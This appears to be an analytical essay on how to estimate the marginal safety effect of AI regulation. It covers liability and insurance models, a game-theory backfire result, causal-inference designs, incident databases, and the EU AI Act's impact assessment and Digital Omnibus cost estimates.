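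Compulsory insurance can greatly strengthen a firm's incentive to take a precaution or remove it, depending on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If the firm had to insure the full $1,000bn, an insurer that could observe the precaution would charge a fair premium of $5bn without it and $4bn with it, so the firm would spend $0.4bn to save $1bn. An insurer that couldn't observe it would charge the same either way, and the firm's incentive would fall from $0.1bn to nothing. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that can't tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer could probably verify that a developer had secured its servers, but would find it harder to judge whether the staff who test for dangerous capabilities were really trying to find them.

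Legislators could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Many of them could pay for the expected harm, though not for the worst case.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm on balance. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers counter this by inspecting, pricing risk, refusing cover and paying for safety research, but they reduce harm on balance only if there is a lot of carelessness to correct. Trout expects little carelessness where a product injures its own customers, since customers can leave, and much more where a catastrophe would hit outsiders. By this test, insurance looks promising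 for frontier AI because developers may be judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm they cause), are racing for market share, and bear the full cost of safety research that also benefits their rivals.

Trout doesn't expect insurers to realise this potential on their own, because ordinary policies tend to exclude catastrophes and competing insurers sometimes underprice risk to win business. Trout proposes a narrow duty on the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own jointly, and would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company sets up to insure itself. Trout works for an AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

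The scheme does not solve the knowledge problem. A single insurer would have to judge frontier models about as well as a regulator would, although it would lose its own money if it judged badly. A duty to insure also needs a statute aimed at AI developers, so the choice between Trout's plan and a licensing law is a choice between two kinds of AI-specific regulation. Courts could adopt much of Weil's strict liability without a new statute.

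### When rules and lawsuits work together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of care. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so a single standard is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. When the two are combined, the standard restrains firms that don't fear lawsuits, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. Once the potential harm exceeds any firm's assets, greater harm no longer strengthens the incentive from liability, so safety depends more on the standard.

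Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is judgment-proof or escapes suit. Their argument, set out fully in a 1987 working paper, starts from the fact that a firm chooses its precautions before it knows what a court will call reasonable. The firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court will find its care inadequate.

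The invented example below has four levels of care. The firm thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would accept level 0, and a 20% chance each that it would require level 1, 2 or 3. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total for society | Firm's expected bill, no rule | Firm's expected bill, level 1 compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12 | not allowed |
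| 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

Level 2 is best for society, but the firm chooses level 1, where it has a 60% chance of escaping liability. A regulator then makes level 1 compulsory. The firm already complies, but the rule still affects it because no court will accept less than level 1. Courts are now equally likely to require level 1, 2 or 3, so the firm's chance of escaping liability at level 1 falls to one in three. That makes level 1 more expensive, so the firm moves to level 2 and expected harm falls from 12 to 7.

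An analyst who counted only the required measure would calculate a marginal effect of zero, because uptake was 100% both before and after the rule. The gain came from better care beyond the legal minimum.

The example also shows why Kolstad and colleagues want the legal minimum set below the ideal level of care when liability is also in force, with liability supplying the rest. They find that firms take too little care when the court's standard is very uncertain, as with genetic engineering, which they describe as too new for anyone to know the standard. The same is true of AI today. When firms are nearly sure of the standard, they tend to take too much care to be safe, and a rule adds to the excess. That wastes money but doesn't make anyone less safe, since in the model a stricter minimum always raises care. In a comment, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that Kolstad and colleagues' proof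 needs one further mild assumption.

Another reason to combine regulation with liability is that damages can't fully compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inefficient for fatal risks when potential victims can affect their own exposure, and that the best policy may include a safety rule. Long chatbot conversations that end in suicide are plausibly such a case.

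### How an AI statute changes tort law

The gain in the example depends on how courts use the new rule. A statute can set a standard of care, so that breaking it counts as negligence or as evidence of it. Several of the families suing OpenAI already make this kind of claim. SB 53 could have a similar effect less directly, because a jury could use a developer's published framework as the developer's own account of what was prudent. A developer that expects this may publish a vaguer framework.

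A statute can also create a safe harbour, a promise that firms which comply with it won't be liable. If compliance with level 1 were a complete defence, the firm would pay only the $3m cost of care at that level, so it would stay there and the rule would add nothing. If courts were already certain to require level 2, the safe harbour would reduce safety. The firm would otherwise have chosen level 2 to avoid liability, but would now drop to level 1, raising expected harm from 7 to 12. The rule's marginal effect would be −5, even with perfect compliance.

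Pre-emption goes further by abolishing the claims, usually when a federal law overrides state law. Firms that ignore the federal rule then face only the federal enforcer. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *Litigation and Regulation* (2009) examines when letting regulation displace lawsuits is efficient, not whether it is safer. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* argues that risk regulation of AI tends to lack compensation for injured people and the feedback that comes from tort cases. Courts and companies learn from each lawsuit about a failure that rule-makers may not have foreseen, so a statute that pre-empts the suits has to provide another source of that information.

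The same safety duties can have a positive, zero or negative marginal effect, depending on the bill's clause about other laws. An analyst who estimates the effect of the duties alone may therefore get the sign wrong.

### Can a weak rule be worse than none?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves, in a game between two companies, that weak AI regulation can leave people less safe than no regulation. The researchers, from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, later published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Several outlets reported it in July 2026, including PYMNTS in *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026).

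A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it into a product, such as a medical assistant. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist sets the model's safety level, and the specialist either raises it or leaves it unchanged. The finished product earns revenue in proportion to its safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

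In the version with safety alone, the table uses their formulas with revenue split equally. The costs and the price of safety are all set to 1, as in their worked example.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
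| Generalist must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because a safer product earns it more. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to meet the minimum alone. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the generalist's profit rises. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum just under the unregulated level will lower safety.

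Rules on both companies work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. Each company would gain if both agreed to invest more, but without a rule the specialist would break the agreement when its turn came. The rule makes the agreement binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than the headlines suggest. It concerns weak rules that apply only to downstream companies. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to model developers, and the EU AI Act covers both developers and downstream companies. New York City's hiring law is a closer match, because its duty falls on employers and a software vendor might leave bias testing to them. The match is still loose, since the law requires an audit rather than a minimum score.

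The result also depends on buyers paying for safety. Otherwise the generalist would invest nothing in safety even without a rule, so a rule couldn't reduce its investment. A hospital may well pay more for a safer clinical tool, but few customers will pay to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon. The backfire argument is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that motivated the frontier laws.

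Other assumptions look doubtful in practice. The specialist in the game can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out, while a company that builds an app can filter a model's answers but can't easily retrain the model. The specialist also has only one supplier, whereas a real company left with almost no profit would threaten to switch to a rival model, and Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring is rarer and smaller when the specialist gets more of the revenue. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer states the conclusion more cautiously, writing that the product "could therefore end up no safer overall".

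The game's most important omission for estimating marginal effects is tort law. The game compares a weak rule with no law at all, but a real generalist that stopped investing in safety would still face negligence and product liability suits. Those suits give it a reason to keep investing, which might shrink or remove the backfire effect, but nobody has yet worked out by how much.

Weak rules could also affect whether legislators pass stronger ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether laws such as SB 53 make stronger ones seem more normal or give legislators an excuse to stop, and finds the evidence unclear. It also argues that backing SB 53 or the RAISE Act didn't crowd out a stronger bill, because neither bill was competing with one.

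## How can a rule's effect be separated from what would have happened anyway?

In theory, an AI rule's marginal effect can be positive, zero or negative, so its size has to come from data. Nobody can observe the same companies in the same year both with and without the rule, so researchers observe one case and estimate the other, which they call the counterfactual.

The easiest comparisons are misleading. A before-and-after comparison, as in the fuel-efficiency example, mixes the rule's effect with everything else that changed. Comparing firms that comply with firms that don't mixes it with other differences between the firms. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) codes 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 against the EU AI Act and two other frameworks, and finds 17 times higher compliance with the Act where internal monitoring had detected the incident. This doesn't show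 that compulsory monitoring would make companies comply, because a company that looks for its own failures is probably careful in other ways too. The paper itself treats selection bias as a threat to any causal reading.

### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't cover.

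In an invented example, States A and B each record 10 harmful incidents per million uses of AI chatbots. Only State A adopts a safety rule. Two years later the rate is 6 in State A and 8 in State B. A before-and-after comparison of State A would attribute the full drop of 4 to the rule. But the rate also fell by 2 in State B, perhaps because the models improved, so the rule's estimated effect is a cut of (10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2. If people in State A use chatbots 500 million times a year, the rule prevents about 1,000 recorded incidents a year, while the before-and-after comparison would give 2,000.

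*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this calculation. Parallel trends means State A's rate would have fallen by the same 2 without the rule. No anticipation means the rule changed nothing before it took effect. No spillover means it changed nothing in State B.

Nobody can check the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened in State A without the rule. If State A's schools had begun teaching pupils about chatbots and the rate would have fallen by 3 anyway, the rule's real effect is 1, half the estimate. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the trends could still have diverged later.

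### Other designs

An event study follows an outcome around a date, such as the day a law passed or enforcement began, and compares what happened next with what the earlier months would have predicted. This assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version for autonomous vehicles, comparing media-reported incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes and regulatory actions. No event had a statistically significant effect, but with only 75 incidents in more than ten years, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, media-reported incidents rose because journalists were writing more about the company, while mandatory crash reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles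 (DMV) show its collisions falling almost to zero.

Event studies work better when the event is a surprise. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority abruptly cut off ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to compare the daily coding output of GitHub users in Italy with that of users elsewhere in Europe, more than 36,000 in all. The ban was close to an ideal natural experiment, but the study measured productivity rather than safety, and the authority acted under the GDPR, which is existing law rather than AI-specific regulation.

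A threshold design compares firms just above a legal cut-off with firms just below it, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike and that firms can't choose their side. For example, SB 53 places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A developer with $510 million and one with $490 million are probably similar, so a jump in safety practice at the line would be good evidence that the heavier duties have an effect. But the design needs dozens of developers near the line, and there may be none.

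Compute thresholds are worse, because developers choose how much computing power to use and can stay just below the cut-off. Researchers can check for clustering there, but finding it would only show that the comparison has failed. Even a valid estimate would apply only to developers near the cut-off, whereas legislators were mainly worried about those far above it.

States pass similar laws at different times, so a staggered-adoption study can compare states that have a law with states that don't have it yet. Companion chatbot laws look like a candidate for this method. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that Washington has joined California and Oregon in passing chatbot laws to protect minors. The analyst must assume that the timing of the laws is unrelated to existing trends in harm, and that the laws are similar enough to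 count as one treatment.

The second of these assumptions looks weak, since *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the think tank FREOPP, stresses that each of California's AI laws has its own definitions and penalties. On timing, Bhargava's preliminary results in *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* show that states tend to legislate after their neighbours do. Copying a neighbour is less of a problem than legislating after a local scandal, because scandals tend to come at peaks in harm that would have passed anyway.

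Comparing states that adopt a rule at different times can also give the wrong answer. Suppose incidents would have stayed at 10 in every state without the rule. State A adopts a slow-acting rule, and its incidents fall to 9 in the first year and 7 in the second. State B adopts the same rule in the second year, and its incidents fall to 9. Incidents fell by 1 in State B that year and by 2 in State A, so an analyst who uses State A as the comparison will conclude that the rule increased incidents in State B. Many older studies used regressions that make this comparison automatically. Comparing each adopter only with states that have no rule yet avoids this error, but it stops working once all the big states have one.

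Randomised inspections give the most trustworthy comparison. The regulator chooses at random which firms to inspect, so inspected and uninspected firms are alike on average. The comparison still assumes that uninspected firms don't react to other firms' inspections and that researchers measure harm the same way in both groups. Violations found by inspectors can't be the outcome, because inspectors record them only at the firms they visit. Researchers can instead use complaints or injuries recorded by someone else, as they have in studies of workplace safety inspections. The design would suit New York City's hiring law. However, it measures what inspections add to a rule, not what the rule adds to existing law.

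### What AI does to the assumptions

The table repeats the two-state example with one problem added in each row. The rule's true effect is to cut the rate by 2, measured with unchanged recording.

| Problem | State A (rule) | State B (no rule) | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 → 6 | 10 → 8 | 2 |
| Firms start complying early | 9 → 6 | 10 → 8 | 1 |
| Firms make half the change in State B too | 10 → 6 | 10 → 7 | 1 |
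| Firms apply one policy everywhere | 10 → 6 | 10 → 6 | 0 |
| Risky use moves to State B | 10 → 6 | 10 → 9 | 3 |
| The rule raises the share of incidents recorded | 10 → 9.6 | 10 → 8 | −1.6 |

Companies are likely to comply early because they get plenty of notice. Bhargava found that AI bills take a median of 10 months to pass, and New York's RAISE Act gives developers another nine months between the final signature and the start date. Talk of regulation may be enough to change companies' behavior. In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, Larsen reports that information about AI regulation made managers value safety more and lowered their intention to adopt AI, although managers may not act on their intentions.

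*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the resulting error equals the anticipation effect, which is the 1 that goes missing in the table. An analyst can move the start date back to when the bill appeared, but then has to guess when firms began to take it seriously. If the two groups drift apart before the official date, the cause could be early compliance, trends that already differed, or both. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) assumes limits on how large the anticipation could be and works out which effects remain possible. This gives a range instead of a single number, which is probably as much as anyone should expect for AI rules.

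Spillover may be the most damaging problem for estimating the effect of the frontier laws. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* describes how companies follow California's rules everywhere when its market is too big to leave and the product is hard to split into versions. Frontier models are very hard to split because developers don't want to train a separate one for other states.

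If firms make some of the same improvements in the comparison states, *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that the estimate is a lower bound on the real effect. When firms have one worldwide policy, that lower bound is zero, which is correct but uninformative. *Three's a crowd* (2026) separates the direct effect from the spillover by adding a group that the rule affects neither directly nor indirectly. That could work for hiring software sold city by city, but it is hard to identify an unaffected group for a chatbot that is available nearly everywhere.

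Standard statistical tests can also show effects that don't exist when a rule covers only a few developers. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that did nothing, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A standard test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time with one treated unit, and still 15% of the time with five. Adding untreated units doesn't help, because the problem is the small number of treated ones. Counting each of a developer's million conversations as a separate observation wouldn't help either, because one company decision changes them all. Better tests exist, but they need stronger assumptions and can easily miss real effects when only a few units are treated.

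Models also change faster than laws. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the Raine family sued OpenAI, and California passed its companion-chatbot law in October. An analyst running an event study could attribute the drop to the model, the lawsuit or the law, depending on which date they picked.

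A reporting duty can make a rule that reduces incidents appear to increase them, as in the table. Suppose State A's true rate is 20 incidents per million uses and people record half of them, giving the 10 in the example. After the rule, the true rate falls to 12, but the reporting duty raises the recorded share to 80%, so the recorded rate is 9.6. Subtracting State B's fall of 2 makes the rule appear to have added 1.6 incidents per million uses, when it actually removed 4.

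### What researchers can measure now

Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes between a regulator's activities, the behaviour of regulated firms, and outcomes in the world. He thinks the best indicators nearly always measure the problem the rule was meant to solve. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an essay that applies his scheme to AI, finds that the main governance indices mostly count laws and strategies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a way to score the text of policies, but leaves the comparison with evidence on implementation to later work.

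For the frontier laws, researchers can already check whether a developer has published a safety framework, count the evaluations and incidents it reports, and time its disclosures. In the formula for the marginal effect, these data mostly measure uptake. They provide almost no information about e, the share of harm that the measure prevents, so the marginal effect would remain unknown even if uptake rose a lot.

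Each measure can also improve while safety doesn't. A developer can run more evaluations and release the model regardless of the results. The RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). If the 72 hours begin when a developer learns of an incident, a developer that hardly monitors its models could have a perfect record of reporting on time.

Proxies can also fall for reasons unrelated to a rule. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, dropped from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, but the drop alone does not show that they made developers more secretive, because a change in the index's criteria or in the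 companies it rates could also lower the average.

### Incident databases

Incident databases seem like the obvious source of data on outcomes. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor, which also collects news reports, reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

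Recorded incidents rose 55% in a year, but ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to about 850 million during 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If AI use in general grew at a similar rate, recorded incidents per use fell. Real harm per use may not have fallen, because the share of incidents that reach a database may have changed too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. Its best guess is that growing under-reporting has the larger effect.

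The counts are also unstable. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) took a peak of 844 a month in early 2024 from the OECD monitor, nearly twice the 2026 figure. That analysis included hazards as well as incidents, so the gap is more likely to come from different counting methods than from improved safety. Its forecasts for 2030 range from about 2,500 incidents a month with unchecked adoption to a decline under strong oversight, but they assume that supervision works, so they can't be evidence that it does.

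California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report each collision to the DMV within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with these more reliable collision reports. Between 2019 and early 2025, the monthly numbers of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting the dates to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.199. Few kinds of AI harm get as much press as robotaxi crashes, so incident databases may well track other harms even less accurately.

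Incident databases are more useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur and for setting a minimum on their number, though even that minimum needs careful interpretation. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries each summarised many cases.

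The researchers based their main estimate on usage data. They calculated that harmful conversations in the US rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought help with self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. Total harm rose, but the harmful share fell from 60% to a third. The calculation applies OpenAI's numbers to every other chatbot, and after allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put only a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per conversation fell.

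### Making a rule measurable in advance

A regulator who wants to know whether a rule works has to prepare before the rule takes effect, because nobody can collect baseline data afterwards. The first step is to survey what firms already do, preferably before they change their practices in anticipation of the bill, and to include some firms that the rule won't cover. That would give u0, the uptake without the rule. For frontier developers, the survey should ask how often they follow their frameworks, not just whether they publish them.

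Phased start dates supply a comparison group. A city could apply a hiring rule to employers in three waves, in an order drawn by lot, and compare those already covered with those still waiting. It also helps to start the reporting duty at least a year before the safety duty, so that the jump in recorded incidents caused by reporting is over before the safety measures begin. Illinois's SB 315 roughly follows this order, with disclosure duties starting a year before the rest. But each duty starts on the same date for all covered developers, and California's and New York's laws will already apply to them.

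Incident definitions need to be the same for everyone and stay fixed for years. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, that another repository includes events that could cause harm, and that recent laws tend to use narrower categories. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing each question in a set form that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. With this form, the regulator has to ask for the number of uses as well as the number of harms, since a count of harms alone indicates little about risk.

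Someone outside the company also has to see the data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers hold full records of their systems, while public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. The EU AI Act sends serious-incident reports to different authorities and doesn't require them to pool or publish what they receive. The California and New York laws don't require the individual reports to be published either. California's DMV rules are a better model because they produce both a count of collisions and the miles driven.

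These preparations leave firms in later waves without the rule for longer. For hiring tools, that delay seems acceptable in exchange for finding out whether audits reduce discrimination. Few legislators would exempt half the frontier developers from biosecurity safeguards to create a comparison group, and doing so would teach them little, because the catastrophe the safeguards are meant to prevent may never happen in either group. For those risks, analysts fall back on break-even analysis, which estimates how much risk a rule would have to remove to justify its cost.

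## What do official impact assessments of AI rules measure?

Legislators usually have to choose a rule before anyone can measure its effects, so officials forecast those effects in a regulatory impact assessment. They describe the problem, define a baseline and list the options. They estimate each option's costs and benefits against the baseline and compare the options.

The EU, the UK and California have all published assessments of AI rules. These assessments estimate costs in detail, sometimes to the euro, but rarely quantify the harm a rule would prevent, so they can't show how much safety the rule adds to existing law.

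### The EU's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied its proposal for the AI Act. The Commission was worried about risks to safety and fundamental rights, weak enforcement, legal uncertainty, public mistrust, and member states passing conflicting laws. It compared five options with a baseline of no AI law:

- Option 1: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
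- Option 2: separate rules for particular sectors or uses.
- Option 3: one law with compulsory requirements for high-risk systems.
- Option 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.
- Option 4: the same requirements for every AI system.

The Commission chose option 3+. It listed the lack of staff and powers at the authorities that enforce existing law as one of the problems, but none of the five options was simply to give those authorities more of both.

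In its baseline, the Commission wrote that EU safety and rights legislation would stay "relevant and applicable to a large number of emerging AI applications", but that violations might grow as AI developed. It also expected revised rules on machinery and product safety, and a new law on online platforms. It did not estimate how much harm these laws would prevent or how much would remain. The main figures in the baseline are forecasts that put the EU's AI market at €32–66 billion in 2025.

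The Commission's impact assessment covers voluntary practice through one example. In June 2020, after claims that facial recognition was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The Commission used this to argue that, without regulation, public backlash could shrink the AI market. But the example is also evidence that companies sometimes withdraw a disputed product without a rule, which would reduce the rule's marginal effect.

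The Commission also treated national laws inconsistently. It argued that member states would probably legislate if the EU did not, and counted the resulting patchwork of laws as a reason to act. But it calculated costs as if those laws would not exist. If member states would have legislated, some of the protection the AI Act provides would have existed anyway.

### What a high-risk system costs

The cost figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had ordered. The researchers used the Standard Cost Model, which lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates the hours each one takes and multiplies them by a wage. The Commission took these maximum costs per AI system from the study:

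| Requirement | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Supplier | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | Supplier | €4,390 |
| Information for users | Supplier | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | Only suppliers that don't follow standard practice | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | User | €7,764 |

The first three add up to about €10,800. The Commission assumed that companies would spend about a third of this anyway, which left €6,000–7,000 per system, or about 4% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop. Some systems would also need an outside check, at €3,000–7,500 each.

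The Commission estimated the EU-wide cost by first taking 4–5% of a €65 billion market, or about €3 billion. It then assumed that only 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

The total leaves out human oversight, which the Commission estimated at €5,000–8,000 a year for each user that needs it. For a system with ten such users, that comes to €50,000–80,000 a year, roughly ten times what the supplier spends on compliance. The published total probably understates the cost of the Act, at least for systems with many users.

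When the Commission estimated the cost of the robustness requirement, it rightly subtracted what companies already do. It reasoned that a company has to make its product work anyway, so the requirement costs a normal company nothing extra. It also expected suppliers of high-risk systems to take above-average precautions without a law. By the same reasoning, the requirement makes those companies' products no safer. Yet the Commission included robustness and accuracy among the new requirements that would bring safety benefits, without making the same subtraction. Most of the safety gain should come from the careless suppliers that would have to pay the extra €10,733, and the Commission did not estimate how many of them there are.

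### How the Commission treated benefits

The assessment's section on safety takes up less than a page and does not estimate deaths, injuries or damage. Renda and colleagues had reviewed the literature on AI harms at length, but none of the four main sections of their study estimates how much harm the requirements would prevent.

The Commission graded the options from "0" (the same as the baseline) to "+++" (much better). On safety and rights, it found the voluntary label no better than the baseline, sectoral rules partly better, options 3 and 3+ better, and option 4 much better. It rejected option 4 because that option would cost about €3 billion, plus €1–3 billion for outside checks, with "no or only small additional benefits". This judgement is probably right, since the extra systems covered by option 4 would be low-risk. But the Commission had no estimate of the benefit to compare with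 the extra cost.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. In its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (European Commission, 2021), the Board found that the draft did not explain how the law would interact with the planned liability rules, exactly what the options contained, or whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. It also asked whether the level of costs affected the best balance between regulation and liability, which is close to the question Shavell studied.

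The Board approved a second draft in early 2021. Its one remaining criticism was that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. A table attached to the opinion lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as a benefit and marks it "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as impossible to calculate, and the Board did not object to this.

The Commission's view on liability is also out of date. It concluded that only the AI Act combined with new liability rules could fully achieve two of its four aims, legal certainty and a single market. The Product Liability Directive went ahead, but the Commission later withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive. The costs have changed too, because legislators added duties during the negotiations, including duties for general-purpose models.

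### The Digital Omnibus: savings from delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, without an impact assessment, to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties and loosen several others. It explained in the proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing, but it could at least have compared delays of different lengths. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates are 16 and 12 months after the original ones, August 2026 and August 2027.

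In place of an assessment, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates yearly savings:

| Change | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties wait for technical standards | €68–204 million |
| The EU's AI Office takes over some national supervision | €3.7 million |
| Mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork | €2.5 million |
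| Suppliers need not register exempt systems | €0.15 million |
| Total | about €297–433 million |

The largest saving comes from multiplying 222,750 companies by an assumed €1,000 each. The Commission noted that companies train their staff in AI even without a legal duty, and meant the €1,000 to cover only the extra cost of the duty. But if companies stop spending that money, some will presumably provide less training. The Commission counted the savings but did not assess what the training had achieved.

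The estimate for the delay rests on 44 responses to a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. When asked how much more compliance would cost without technical standards, 20% of respondents said at least 80% more, 13.33% said 50–80% more and 26.67% said 20–50% more. The rest gave no figure. The Commission concluded that costs would rise by 34% on average and applied this to its 2021 total cost estimate, which included outside checks, to get €68–204 million (0.34 × €200–600 million).

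The 34% can be reproduced by taking the middle of each range, counting the top group as exactly 80%, and counting the 40% who gave no figure as zero (0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34). Leaving out those who gave no figure would raise the share to 57% and make the saving €113–340 million. The percentages fit only 15 or 30 answers out of 44 responses, so at most 18 companies supplied the figures behind the estimate. The 34% was also multiplied by a 2021 total that was itself a maximum, which the Commission had expected to be too high in practice.

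The European Commission did not estimate how much safety would be lost by postponing the Act's duties. In its working document, it argued that the changes don't alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them, so the effect on safety should stay the same. That may be true after 2028, but it can be true during the delay only if the duties would have had no effect in those months. The Commission admitted in the same document that postponement could delay the benefits for fundamental rights, and called this proportionate. In the proposal published alongside it, the Commission said it did not expect the effect on rights to change.

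The delay may not have reduced safety much. Many technical standards were not ready, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the duties. Without the delay, companies might have complied slowly or badly, at high cost. Consumer groups and other NGOs replied that delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. If companies were already improving their systems to meet the original deadline, postponing it could reduce safety even before August 2026.

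Delaying the high-risk duties by a year also saves companies the ordinary cost of compliance, which brings the total saving to €268–804 million on the Commission's figures. The delay is worthwhile if the duties would have prevented harm worth less than that in a year. The Commission did not make this comparison, and it could not have done so from its 2021 assessment, which supplied the costs for the 2025 calculation but no estimate of the safety benefit.

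The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the lack of a comprehensive assessment and called the estimates of savings simplistic and one-sided. It argued that negative effects could outweigh the savings, for example if looser rules created new legal uncertainty.

### The UK's study of two kinds of regulation

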